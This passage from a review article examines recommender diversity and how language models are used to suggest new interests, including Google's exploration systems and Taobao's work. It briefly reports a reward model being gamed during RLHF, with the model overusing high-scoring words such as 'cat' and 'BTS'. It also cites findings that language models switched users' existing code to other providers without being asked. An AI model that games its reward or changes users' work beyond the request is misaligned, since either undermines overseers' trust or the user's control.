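A higher β pushes the recommender harder to blur the communities. Training also requires examples of items the user did not choose. The method draws more of these from the user's own community, which moves such items down the list. Finally, it blends the new scores with the original recommender's, giving the new scores more weight for users whose histories are concentrated in one community.

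The table compares three versions of one widely used recommender, LightGCN, on lists of 20.

| Dataset and measure | Original | With MMR | Community method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books, own-community share | 80.8% | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Amazon books, recall | 4.16% | 4.14% | 4.47% |
| Gowalla, own-community share | 90.9% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| Gowalla, recall | 18.3% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| MovieLens, own-community share | 65.1% | 61.9% | 59.4% |
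| MovieLens, recall | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.3% |

The method widened the lists a little without losing accuracy, but MMR, adapted to balance communities, achieved most of that widening on Amazon books and more than half of it elsewhere. Much of the gain in accuracy may come from blending. Without blending, the own-community share on Amazon books fell to 62.4%, but recall dropped to 4.02%, below the original. Averaging two models often improves accuracy, so a fairer comparison would be with a blend of two ordinary recommenders.

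Recommending items from outside a user's community also doesn't necessarily introduce them to a new interest. On Gowalla, where users share their locations, communities probably follow geography, so an item from another community might be a similar café in a different city. Tang and colleagues leave tests over several rounds of recommendation to future work.

### Where the knowledge of interests comes from

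All these methods depend on the platform's own data to judge which interests go together. MMR uses relevance scores from a ranking model trained on engagement, and calibration reproduces the mix of interests in the user's history. Bandits learn from recorded transitions, Gao and colleagues' system estimates interests from logs, and Tang and colleagues find communities in similar logs.

*Leveraging large language model embeddings to enhance diversity* (Chen, 2025), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured similarity between items with numbers that a language model computed from their content. Using this measure to reorder candidates gave the greatest variety of meaning among the methods tested, with relatively small losses in precision. Blending it into the scores that selected the candidates added almost no variety. Content can show that pottery differs from football,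 but not which football fans would enjoy pottery. A bandit can find that out only by showing pottery to many fans who will skip it.

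## Asking a language model for recommendations directly

A language model could supply what all these methods lack, a source of links between interests that does not depend on the platform's own logs. The case for using one has four steps, and researchers can check each separately:

1. A platform's logs record responses only to items it has shown, so they can't reveal an interest that it never tried.
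2. A language model learned which interests go together from other text, so its associations don't share the logs' gaps.
3. The model can therefore link interests that the logs have never linked, such as football and pottery.
4. Users will like some of the items these links lead to.

Few dispute the gap in the logs, although searches reveal some interests that a platform's recommendations missed. The other steps depend on the language model. The simplest way to test them is to give an unadapted model a user's history and ask it to recommend items.

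### One prompt and its answer

Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, tried 30 wordings of such a prompt on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of their examples describes a reader who likes science fiction with strong characters and detailed worlds, and who enjoyed *Dune* and *Ender's Game*. The answer is Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, described as known for its world-building and treatment of social questions. The suggestion is sensible and required no data on other readers, but the book is still science fiction, so it doesn't introduce the reader to a new interest.

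The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the prompt only listed a user's favourites and asked for 50 recommendations, about 71% of the lists were too short or repeated items. Adding worked examples still left duplicates in 44% of lists. When asked to reason step by step, the model ran out of space after about 26 items. The best prompt told the model to act as a recommender system and return only names, which eliminated the duplicates.

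### Practical faults

An unadapted model has no list of what the platform stocks. Even with the best prompt, 2,740 book suggestions, 870 music suggestions and 234 film suggestions matched nothing in the test catalogues, though all ranked below 23rd place. Some were real items that the catalogues lacked, and others may not exist. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested a recommender in which a language model writes the titles. The share of invalid suggestions ranged from 4% for films to 13% for local businesses, and they included a restaurant called "BistroChili's". The language model was small and dated from 2022, so current models probably invent less. Checking each title against the catalogue catches these errors but leaves gaps in the list.

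New items are a harder problem, because the model's training data can't cover a product launched after training. Putting a description in the prompt helps only partly. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5, rank five product pages, changing only the names on one of them. That page's average rank worsened from 3.21 with its real brand and product names to 3.65 with invented names, which represented a new product. Rewriting the page in a clearer or more authoritative style improved its average rank by only 0.02 places.

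Input length is also a limit. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (Andre, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) cut its list of candidate items from 1,000 to 500 because small open models could not keep track of the longer list. Newer models accept far more text, but a prompt still can't hold a catalogue of millions of items or the histories of all the other users that collaborative filtering learns from.

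A language model writes its answer one token at a time, which is often too slow for a live feed. Preparing the output in advance avoids the delay but still costs money. Park and colleagues paid about $122 per simulated period to have GPT-4o write profiles for a book dataset with 34,000 users, and a commercial platform would have far more users than that.

### Is a language model less biased towards popular items?

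Because people write more about famous films than obscure ones, a language model might be expected to recommend famous films too often. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, tested this on MovieLens by giving four models each user's viewing history and asking for ten films. They measured

popularity difference = average ln(popularity) of recommended films − average ln(popularity) of films the user had watched

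where a film's popularity is its number of ratings. A score of zero means that the recommendations are as popular as the user's usual choices. The logarithm stops a few blockbusters from dominating the average. Raising e to the power of the score turns it into a ratio, so 0.69 means that the recommended films are typically twice as popular. The hit rate measures how often the ten films included one that the user had rated but the researchers had held back.

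| Recommender | Hit rate | Popularity difference | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 0.014 | 1.46 | 4.3 |
| Collaborative filtering, similar films | 0.282 | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Collaborative filtering, similar users | 0.411 | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.067 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.081 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.054 | 0.38 | 1.5 |

Most of the language models favoured popular films less than collaborative filtering did, but their hit rates were far lower. Low popularity bias is easy to achieve without accuracy, since random recommendations scored −4.02. When Lichtenberg and colleagues asked GPT-4 for niche films, the ratio fell from 1.5 to about 0.4, and the hit rate fell from 0.081 to 0.005. They point out that some of the niche suggestions may have been good films missing from the dataset.

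Whether a language model seems biased toward popular items also depends on the method it is compared with. In Di Palma and colleagues' test on music, the artists GPT-4 recommended had an average of 102 recorded interactions, compared with 153 for the most accurate ordinary method, which used collaborative filtering. On books, the most accurate ordinary method matched genres and authors and ignored what other people chose. Its recommendations averaged only 7 interactions, compared with 40 for GPT-4's. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that unadapted models often have weaker popularity bias than traditional systems but can also amplify it.

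The language model's role also matters. Park and colleagues found that when the model wrote titles, the recommended items were about as popular as users' real choices or slightly less popular. Models that wrote user profiles or generated extra training data pushed recommendations towards popular items on all three datasets. The profiles were also unreliable. GPT-4o got 93% of occupations wrong when inferring them from people's film ratings, and it labelled many viewers film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the dataset.

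### Brands and cultures

The most recent evidence on popularity comes from Monaco and colleagues, who collected 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions from three AI search engines. Brands in the most-searched fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, and letting the engines search the web did not reduce this advantage. Describing the buyer reduced it slightly. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 1 more answer per hundred when the buyer was not described, and in 0.8 to 0.9 more when the buyer was described.

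Famous brands may sell better products, so these counts alone don't prove bias. The product-page experiment held the product constant, and a brand's fame mattered less than whether it was recognizable at all. A well-known brand ranked only 0.05 places above a less-known one, a difference indistinguishable from zero, but the less-known brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented one. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that familiar brands win almost every time when products are identical, but lose this dominance when the products differ in quality. This finding is more reassuring for goods with specifications to compare than for songs and films.

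Some models also favour particular companies, which researchers call provider bias. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that language models preferred certain providers' services when writing software, and sometimes switched a user's existing code to a different service without being asked.

Cultural bias is more directly relevant to the range of a feed. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT and Mixtral to list the top 100 musicians in various categories and to rate countries' musical cultures, and found a strong preference for Western music in both tasks. Andre and colleagues found that users with no stated traits got mostly Western films, much like users described as Western. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rank American holidays accurately but do much worse with cultural events in Sub-Saharan Africa and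 Southeast Asia. A language model is therefore likely to be least useful to audiences whose culture has little presence online.

### Similar answers for different users

If millions of people consult the same few models, the recommendations they get could converge. Andre and colleagues asked models to pick 20 items from a list of 500, first for a user with no stated traits and then for users with a stated trait such as gender or nationality. The overlap scores for a mid-sized version of Google's Gemma 3 imply that about 17 of the 20 songs and about 12 of the 20 films stayed the same when a trait was added. These imaginary users had no history, so the model had little information on which to base different answers.

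Di Palma and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real users' histories and got mixed results. Across all users, its top-ten lists included 553 of 1,862 films, compared with 744 for the most accurate ordinary method. GPT-4 also recommended fewer different books than the most accurate ordinary method, but more musical artists. These figures don't measure how varied each person's list was.

### Memorised test sets

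Film recommendation, particularly on MovieLens, is a poor test of language models because the ratings have been freely available online for years. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) prompted models to reproduce a MovieLens dataset of a million ratings. They reported memorisation rates of 80.8% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. *GLoSS* (2025) quotes 5.8% for a much smaller Llama model. Models that had memorised more also recommended better, according to *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026). This doesn't prove that memorisation caused the better results, since larger models tend both to memorise more and to recommend better.

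*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a stricter test, which found almost no memorisation. Three open models were shown all but the last of a user's choices and asked to name the last one. They were right at most 0.22% of the time on MovieLens, and never on book and beauty data. The two results are compatible, because a model could reproduce much of a dataset and still fail to recall one person's final choice. The stricter test also did not include GPT-4.

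Leaked test data can raise or lower a recommender's scores. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, trained a language model on a sample of the test dataset mixed with six times as much data from unrelated datasets, then built seven recommenders on that model. Across two test datasets, accuracy rose in six of the 14 cases and fell in eight, by up to 12.5%. On Amazon books, the changes put one recommender ahead of another that had clearly scored higher before. Subtracting a fixed amount for leakage therefore can't correct published scores. The safest remedy is to test on data created after the model's training.

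### Describing items as vectors

A more limited design uses a language model only to turn each item's text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that items with similar meanings get similar vectors. The platform computes these once and stores them, so no language model has to run while the user waits. An ordinary recommender then picks from the catalogue, so it can't invent items.

Chen's master's thesis tested such vectors on three datasets from different domains and found that they made recommendation lists more varied when used for reordering, but not when blended into the scores. The gains from blending were especially small on sparse data. Reordering probably did better because it penalises items that resemble each other, whereas blending favours items that resemble what the user already likes. The evaluation also favours reordering, because reordering spreads items out by meaning and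 variety of meaning is one of the measures.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Information Cocoons*, go further with a system called HERec. It works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 condenses the text about each user and item into a short profile, and a text encoder turns the profile into a vector.
2. A separate network learns vectors for the same users and items from recorded behaviour.
3. Training pulls each item's two vectors together in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which room grows exponentially with distance from the centre.
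4. An algorithm groups the results into a tree, in which each layer has half as many clusters as the one below.
5. The user chooses what share of the recommendations to replace, and how far up the tree to look for replacements.

Hyperbolic space suits tree-like data because it keeps distant branches apart. Two points at distance 3 from the centre, in directions at right angles, are 4.2 apart on a flat surface but 5.3 apart in hyperbolic space. That is close to 6, the distance between them through the centre, much as the route between two twigs runs back through the trunk. Popular items tend to sit near the centre and niche ones near the edge.

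The table compares HERec with LightGCN, an ordinary recommender, and HICF, a hyperbolic recommender that uses no text. All figures are for lists of 20 items.

| Dataset and measure | LightGCN | LightGCN with text | HICF | HERec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books, recall | 14.3% | 14.7% | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| Amazon books, average distance between items | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Yelp, recall | 11.4% | 11.6% | 11.7% | 12.2% |
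| Yelp, average distance between items | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Google reviews, recall | 14.3% | 14.4% | 15.2% | 16.0% |
| Google reviews, average distance between items | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

HERec's recommendations were more accurate and more varied than LightGCN's, but HICF achieved most of the gain in variety without text. Adding text to LightGCN slightly improved its accuracy and had no consistent effect on variety. Ma and colleagues also tested HERec without its text component but reported only accuracy, so the language model's contribution to variety remains unknown.

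The text seems to have helped most with obscure items. On Amazon books, HERec's recall beat HICF's by 8.6% for the less popular four-fifths of items and by 3.6% for the rest. The user's control over exploration also worked as intended, since replacements from higher up the tree made lists more varied and less accurate. All these tests used stored data, so no one has shown that people would use the control or enjoy the results.

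### How much of the case holds

Unadapted models have knowledge that the logs lack, and it is most useful when the logs contain little about each user. In Di Palma and colleagues' book data, which had only about nine records per reader, GPT-4 scored nearly twice as high as the best ordinary method on a standard measure of ranking quality. It also beat the ordinary methods on all three datasets for users with ten or fewer recorded choices, but some of those groups were tiny. The precision figures for MovieLens are all multiples of 1/130, which implies 13 users with ten recommendations each. GPT-4 made five correct suggestions in that group, and the best ordinary method made three.

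A language model's world knowledge is less independent of recommender logs than advocates of this approach assume. Its training text has its own skew towards famous, Western and long-established things, and may include the ratings that researchers use as test data.

Researchers have done little to test whether the models link interests that are not already linked in the logs. These studies measured accuracy, popularity and coverage, and a model can do well on all three by suggesting more science fiction to a science fiction reader. A direct test would measure how often a model suggests a topic that no user in the logs has moved to from the topics in the person's history.

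Stored data also can't be used to tell whether users would like the new links. If a model recommends pottery to a football fan who has never seen a pottery video, it counts as a miss in the test, even if the fan would have enjoyed it. Only a live experiment can show this, and the faults of direct prompting make one hard to run on a large platform. YouTube's engineers avoided many of these faults by asking the language model only for a topic and leaving the choice of videos to an ordinary recommender.

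## Using a language model to choose new interests for each viewer

Between 2024 and 2026, Google engineers described four versions of a system in which a language model picks new interests for people who watch videos. In each version, an ordinary recommender picks the videos on the chosen topic, so the model can't invent videos and doesn't need to know about the latest uploads. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* describes the several retrieval systems that Google's short-video platform already had. The language model's topics add another set of candidate videos, which compete with the rest in the ranker.

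### Two old interests and a new one

Wang and colleagues published the first version in 2024. In it, an interest is a cluster from the topic tree that Google's hierarchical bandit used. The engineers chose the level of the tree with 761 clusters, each of which gets roughly equal traffic and has a short list of keywords.

The language model, Google's Gemini Pro, receives the keywords of two clusters that a viewer has watched recently. It has to write the keywords of a different cluster that the viewer will watch next. The system works as follows:

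1. The engineers run the model in advance on every possible pair of clusters. There are 761 × 761, or 579,121, of these, and the run takes a few hours.
2. They store the answers in a table.
3. When a viewer opens the app, the system draws two videos from the past 30 days of that person's history, favouring those the person responded to well.
4. It finds the clusters of the two videos and looks up the pair's new cluster in the table.
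5. The recommender that normally picks from the whole platform picks videos from that cluster only.

With the table, no language model has to run while the viewer waits, and one run serves everybody. But the table also limits the model to two past clusters, because a table for three would need 441 million rows. Two clusters reveal little about someone who watches forty. The suggestion has to differ from the two clusters in the prompt, but the paper describes no check that it is absent from the rest of the viewer's history.

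### Why the training examples needed balance

Gemini needed fine-tuning to write keywords that exactly match one of the 761 clusters and to learn how viewers move between interests. The engineers collected from the logs about 250,000 cases in which a viewer with two interests had taken up a third. For each cluster, they kept the ten pairs that most often led to it, which gave 7,610 examples.

They also trained a model on 7,610 examples drawn at random, and it named a few clusters repeatedly across the table. Suppose 5% of the moves in the logs lead to comedy clips and one in 20,000 leads to pottery. A random sample would contain about 380 examples that end in comedy and probably none that end in pottery. The model would then offer comedy to many viewers as their "new" interest, which would reintroduce popularity bias. With ten examples for every cluster, no clusters dominated the answers,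 and fewer went almost unused. A drawback of this balancing is that the ten most common routes to a rare topic may each be based on only a handful of viewers.

One published example pairs a cluster about buses and trucks with one about coconuts, durians and other fruit, and the correct answer is a cluster about sharks, dolphins and whales. General knowledge gives no obvious reason to expect that answer, so the model learns the habits of the platform's viewers from at least some of the examples.

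The model learned the format first. By about 2,000 training steps, over 99% of its answers matched a cluster. Its recall on held-back moves, or how often it named the cluster a viewer had actually moved to, peaked at about 3,000 steps, and the engineers stopped training there. This recall was far lower than on the training examples, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the model relies on its world knowledge and has not memorised the logs.

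High recall on training examples and low recall on new ones is poor evidence for that claim, because this gap usually indicates memorisation. Low recall also doesn't prove that the suggestions are bad, since stored data can't show whether viewers would have liked them.

In live tests, the system drew a larger share of its impressions from clusters the viewer had never interacted with than any existing recommender on the platform did. Viewers responded better to its recommendations than to those from the existing exploration systems, and about as well as to those from systems that stick to known tastes. Total watch time and the number of people who watched for at least ten minutes were both higher than in a control group without the new system.

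To measure breadth, the engineers counted how many users had watched videos from N different clusters in the past seven days, for values of N from 20 to 200. The new system beat the hierarchical bandit. Because N starts at 20, the measure misses a viewer who goes from three interests to six, and filter bubbles affect such viewers most. The count also rises when people watch more, and watch time had risen.

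### Learning from viewers without rebuilding the loop

The first model's suggestions were sometimes new but irrelevant. For pairs of clusters that are hard to connect, it often proposed something with no logical link to either. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, which describes the second version, reports that trying to fix this by fine-tuning the first model on more of the logs made no difference to novelty in live tests. The engineers also feared that more fine-tuning would strengthen the feedback loop, because the model repeated its training data about 40% of the time.

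That figure fits badly with the earlier argument that the model had not memorised the logs. The engineers do not explain what they counted as repetition, so the extent of the conflict is unclear. The training pairs make up at most 1.3% of the table, so repeating the answers to those pairs alone would not affect the rest. But if 40% of all the model's answers followed routes from the training data, the logs would still determine many of the new interests.

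The engineers next tried reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns to predict how much people will like an output, and training pushes the language model towards outputs with high predicted scores. The training failed quickly, and after 5,000 steps only 2% of answers were in the correct format, down from over 99%. The language model had also learned to constantly use words that earned high scores, such as "cat", "toys" and "BTS" (a Korean pop group). The reward model scored how appealing a topic was but did not reliably penalise an answer that matched none of the 761 clusters.

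The solution that worked keeps the first model as it is and adds a second one to select from its suggestions:

1. For every pair of clusters and every suggestion that viewers have already seen, the engineers calculate the average response, such as the share of plays that count as positive. They discard cases with little feedback.
2. They train the second language model to predict this response. For instance, people interested in photography and dogs had preferred wildlife documentaries to boats.
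3. The first model writes five times as many suggestions as the system needs, at a setting that makes its answers more varied.
4. The second model scores them, and the table stores the best.

Selection protects the format because it can only choose among things the first model wrote. If 1% of the suggestions are malformed and the selector keeps a fifth of them, at most 5% of those it keeps can be malformed, even if it prefers every malformed one. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it has no such ceiling. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines a standard formula for how far choosing the best of n samples moves the output away from the original model:

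drift = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The drift grows slowly with the number of samples, from 0 for one sample to 0.8 for five and 2.9 for fifty. Writing the suggestions takes about five times as much computing, but all the extra work happens in advance, so viewers do not wait for it.

Viewers responded better to the selected suggestions and finished more of the videos. Novelty fell slightly but was still the highest of any recommender on the platform. A selector that stopped training at 50,000 steps, when its accuracy at picking the best suggestions levelled off, pleased viewers more than one trained for much longer.

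The engineers also changed how they count interests. The new measure adds up the number of clusters that each viewer engaged with, so a viewer with 12 and a viewer with 3 contribute 15. It rises when a viewer goes from three interests to six, but it can also rise when heavy viewers gain interests and light viewers gain none. The total rose, with a larger increase among active viewers. The engineers suspect that the selector reflects active viewers' tastes best because those viewers supply most of the feedback.

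They describe people's reactions to the model's suggestions as independent of the rest of the system. This is doubtful, because an ordinary recommender chose the videos that people reacted to. Once the selector is running, people react only to topics it lets through, so a topic that gets poor reactions early on may never be shown again. This creates a new feedback loop, in which the system learns about topics instead of single videos.

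### Keeping the table current

Viewers' habits change quickly. In *Balancing Fine-tuning and RAG*, Meng, Ling and colleagues (2025) listed the five clusters that viewers most often turned to after each pair of clusters, and compared the lists month to month. The average overlap on the Jaccard index was 0.17. Two lists of five score about that when they share one or two clusters, so most of a typical list changed within a month. Some of this change may be chance, since a few viewers can change the list for a rare pair.

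Fine-tuning is expensive, so Google repeats it only monthly. If fewer than 90% of the new model's answers match a cluster, or if its recall on held-back data is below 1.5%, an engineer has to investigate. A working system can therefore have recall as low as 1.5%. If only the exact next cluster counts as correct, a model at that threshold would miss the viewer's actual next interest 98.5% of the time, but it would still be right about eleven times as often as random guessing, which would score about 0.13%.

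Between fine-tunings, the engineers refresh the table several times a week using retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up fresh information and adding it to the prompt. The information comes from the platform's recent logs, not from news or reference works. For each pair, the system retrieves the cluster that viewers most often turned to next. If ten viewers went on to cooking, eight to travel and two to chess, the prompt mentions cooking. This keeps the model current about the platform's audience, but may leave it unaware of a new sport or film that the audience has yet to find. It also gives the model the most common next choice in the logs, although the model's purpose is to look beyond them.

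The model gave the same answer with and without retrieval only 7.8% of the time. Asking the same question twice without retrieval gave the same answer 37.5% of the time, so much of the model's choice is random anyway. Many of the answers with retrieval also differed from the retrieved cluster, so the model did not simply copy what it received.

In a live test, retrieval raised the number of satisfied outcomes by 0.11% (95% confidence interval 0.00% to 0.21%) and cut the dissatisfaction rate by 0.05%. Meng and colleagues do not report whether the suggestions became more or less novel. Offline, retrieval made the model's answers agree more often with what viewers watched next. This is expected when the prompt contains the logs, and it is not evidence that feeds became more varied.

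### Reasoning over video frames

A list of keywords leaves out much of what a video shows, so the third version, described in *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2025), also uses images. Gemini 1.5 receives four evenly spaced frames from a single video that the viewer has engaged with, describes what they show, and then names the cluster to recommend next.

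Offline tests guided these choices. Frames gave clearly higher recall than text. Frames and text together, with no reasoning step, did worse than frames alone. When asked to reason first, the model reached about the same best recall but learned the valid cluster names faster. Using more than four frames helped little for videos under a minute. A thumbnail worked better than a single sampled frame, probably because people choose thumbnails to sum up the video.

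This version aims for more modest discoveries than the first. It counts a recommendation as serendipitous if it comes from a different cluster than the current video but the same broader group. If rugby and football both belong to sport, for example, rugby would qualify after a football video but pottery would not. The engineers chose this rule after finding in the logs that viewers were more satisfied with such videos than with ones from the same cluster. But the rule offers little escape from a filter bubble, because someone whose feed has shrunk to sport would see more kinds of sport. Sukiennik and colleagues had already found this pattern in a feed without this system.

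The paper also measures novelty differently, as the share of the model's impressions that no other recommender on the platform supplied. The new system had the highest share, but a system that picked videos at random would also score well. In a test of more than 30 days, more people watched for over ten minutes a day, and viewers engaged with a larger number of different videos. The paper does not report whether they engaged with more topics. The advantage over other recommendations was largest when the starting video was visually interesting, which supports the idea that the frames helped.

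Running a model on billions of videos would cost too much, so the engineers process only the most popular ones, which account for 80% of impressions. The system therefore has no suggestion ready when someone watches an obscure video. A full run takes up to 12 hours, and later runs are about five times faster because they cover only videos new to the list.

### Profiles in plain words

The fourth version, from June 2026, drops the table. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that two recent videos cannot represent a person's long-term interests, and that a few hundred fixed clusters lose detail. Their model reads video titles from a long watch history, grouped by video similarity, and writes a profile. For each group, the model names the interest and adds three related but new exploratory interests.

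Grouping made the profiles more specific. In one example, the model wrote only "bengali tv shows" when given the titles in viewing order, but named individual series when given them in groups. In offline tests, grouping videos by meaning gave better summaries than grouping them by how they look and sound, though the live test grouped them by look and sound.

Large models wrote better profiles, but running one for billions of viewers is too expensive. The engineers therefore had Gemini 1.5 Pro write profiles for tens of thousands of viewers, then used these to train two smaller models, Gemini Flash and Gemini Nano, to imitate it, a method called distillation. If a viewer arrives without an up-to-date profile, the system writes one in the background and uses it on the next visit. For each request, the system randomly picks one known and one exploratory interest from the profile, and the ordinary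 recommender looks for videos related to each.

Nano completed the task in the right form 0.07% of the time before this training and 99% of the time afterwards. It did less well at thinking of new interests. Another language model compared the small models' exploratory interests with their teacher's for novelty and creativity. Flash's final score was 0.023 and Nano's was −0.018, and Nano's score fell as training continued. The engineers think Nano is probably too small to do this part well, but they used it in the live test to save time and money. The test may therefore understate what a larger model could do.

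In a survey of thousands of US viewers, more than 80% said the profile's label fitted a group of their videos very or extremely closely, and 71% were strongly interested in more on the topic. The questions only covered known interests, so the survey doesn't show whether viewers liked the exploratory ones.

The live test lasted over 30 days and compared viewers who had profiles with viewers who got the usual system. Watch time and the number of topics that people engaged with each rose by 0.04%. The number of active users and the number of people with several lasting topics each rose by 0.03%. For someone who watches an hour a day, the increase in watch time is about a second and a half a day. Since topics and watch time rose by the same percentage, people may have engaged with more topics largely because they watched more. Most of the gain in satisfied watch time came from casual viewers,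 for whom ordinary recommenders have little data.

### Does the ranker hold new interests back?

The exploratory videos in this test received 40.91% fewer impressions than videos for known interests, but were 13.6% more likely to be viewed when shown. That works out to about a third fewer views (0.591 × 1.136 = 0.67). Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranker struggles to show new content, and that the exploratory interests reveal tastes a traditional recommender misses. If so, the platform could gain views by showing more exploratory videos.

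An unbiased ranker could produce the same two figures. Suppose each kind of interest supplies 100 videos, and the ranker correctly estimates the viewer's chance of watching each one and shows those with at least a 40% chance.

| Chance that the viewer watches | Known interests | Exploratory interests |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 videos | 43 videos |
| 40% | 60 videos | 16 videos |
| 10% | None | 41 videos |
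| Videos shown | 100 | 59 |
| Average chance among those shown | 48% | 55% |

The exploratory videos get 41% fewer impressions, and viewers are about 14% more likely to watch the ones they see. But the ranker in this example applied the same rule to every video, and showing the other 41 videos would have made the feed worse. The real ranker may also have let through only the safest exploratory videos. To find out, the engineers could take exploratory and other videos with the same borderline score and show viewers a random sample of each. If viewers watched the exploratory ones more often, the ranker would be scoring them too low.

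Other platforms have had the same problem. Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) report in *PIE* that a well-optimised ranker usually demotes videos whose appeal is uncertain. On Facebook Watch, they bypassed the ranker by reserving about 6% of impressions for creators new to the viewer. In a four-week test, they measured the effect of showing these videos separately from the effect of training the recommender on viewers' responses. A "strong connection" means a viewer has engaged repeatedly with one creator.

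| Viewers see the new creators | Recommender trains on the responses | Engagement | Strong connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% | No significant change |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change | +3.50% |

The 0.53% loss suggests that the ranker correctly predicted, on average, less immediate engagement from the new creators. The data those creators generated was valuable enough to make up for the loss, but a ranker optimized only for the next click does not account for that value.

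*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a ranker does underrate unfamiliar items. It compared several remedies in two-week tests on the YouTube Music homepage. Raising the scores of new releases gave them more impressions for a few days, but other parts of the system then pushed them back down because the extra impressions had not led to clicks. Changing how the ranker learns worked better for music the listener had not played before. Familiar songs tend to sit at the top of the page, where they attract clicks partly because of their position. The engineers added a small network during training to absorb the effect of position and device, and removed it when ranking. Engagement with unfamiliar music rose by 4.70%, and overall homepage engagement did not change significantly.

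This gain required no language model, but it is not directly comparable with Google's video results because an unfamiliar song may belong to the listener's favourite genre. The change also reduced engagement with releases from the past week by 3.39%, because new songs by popular artists had benefited from the old bias.

*From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence from the video feed of Taobao, a shopping company. Taobao's ranker overestimated clicks by 14.7% in categories that the user had not seen recently, and by 4.2% in the rest. A ranker can overestimate clicks on unfamiliar items and still show few of them, because familiar items score higher. A low number of impressions is therefore not enough to show that a ranker is biased against new interests.

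### The comparison Google has not reported

The four papers and the study of retrieval cannot be combined to measure a trend, because they define novelty differently and give no numbers for most of their results. The first three papers present their live results mainly as charts of relative change, without the underlying totals.

| Version | What the language model reads | What counts as new | Live gains in figures |
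|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, table | Keywords of two clusters | A cluster the viewer has never interacted with | Charts only |
| 2025, with selector | Keywords of two clusters | A cluster the viewer has never interacted with | Charts only |
| June 2025, video frames | Four frames of one video | An impression that no other recommender supplied | Charts only |
| October 2025, retrieval | Two clusters and the commonest next one | Not measured | +0.11% satisfied outcomes |
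| June 2026, profiles | Titles from a long history | Topics engaged with, new or not | +0.04% watch time and topics |

A larger gap concerns the control groups. In the test of profiles, for example, the control group had the usual recommender with nothing in place of the profiles. Any extra source of unfamiliar videos might have produced the same gains, whether or not it drew on world knowledge. To separate the two, every group would need the same number of suggestions and the same recommender to pick the videos, with only the choice of topic differing:

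- One group would get a random topic that the viewer has not watched, which would measure the effect of novelty as such.
- Another would get the unfamiliar topic that viewers with similar histories most often moved to, which would measure what the logs can achieve.
- The last would get the language model's choice.

To show that world knowledge adds something, the language model would have to beat both random topics and topics chosen from the logs. If it beat only the random topics, its choices would be sensible but no better than the platform could make without it. Even if it beat both, some of its skill could come from fine-tuning on the logs. The engineers could check this by training a copy on the same examples with meaningless codes in place of the keywords, so that the copy could not use world knowledge about the topics.

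The closest comparison in Google's papers is the 2024 one with the hierarchical bandit, which also chooses a cluster and lets the same kind of recommender choose the videos. The language model's suggestions were more novel, yet viewers responded to them better, which novelty alone does not easily explain. But the bandit could return to interests the viewer was already known to have, so the comparison doesn't hold novelty constant.

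Fan and colleagues ran a test on Taobao that included the random group but no language model. Adding items from random categories that the user had not seen for 15 days raised the number of new categories users encountered by 0.12% and reduced video views by 0.17%, but neither change was significant. In another group, the added items also came from unfamiliar categories, but the ranker had scored these items highly in the past 30 days without ever showing them. Users in this group encountered 3.47% more new categories, and video views did not fall.

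Novelty alone had almost no effect there, so the choice of topic matters a great deal. But Taobao made its successful choices using a ranker trained on its own logs, with almost no extra computation, and a language model would have to improve on that. It has the best chance of doing so for people who rarely use a platform. Taobao's method did not increase variety for its least active users, because the ranker had scored too few items for them, whereas Google's written profiles increased satisfied viewing most among casual viewers.

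## Training a language model to suggest unexpected products

Google fine-tuned its first model on any move from two interests to a third, including unsurprising ones. Engineers at the Chinese shopping app Taobao instead trained a language model on clicks that looked serendipitous, meaning the product was both unexpected and liked. The resulting system, SERAL, supplies products to the "Guess What You Like" feed on Taobao's homepage. Xi, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Bursting Filter Bubble*. They argue that prompting alone would not have worked because models without this training judge serendipity differently from people, handle long histories poorly and respond too slowly for a live feed.

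### Which clicks count as serendipity

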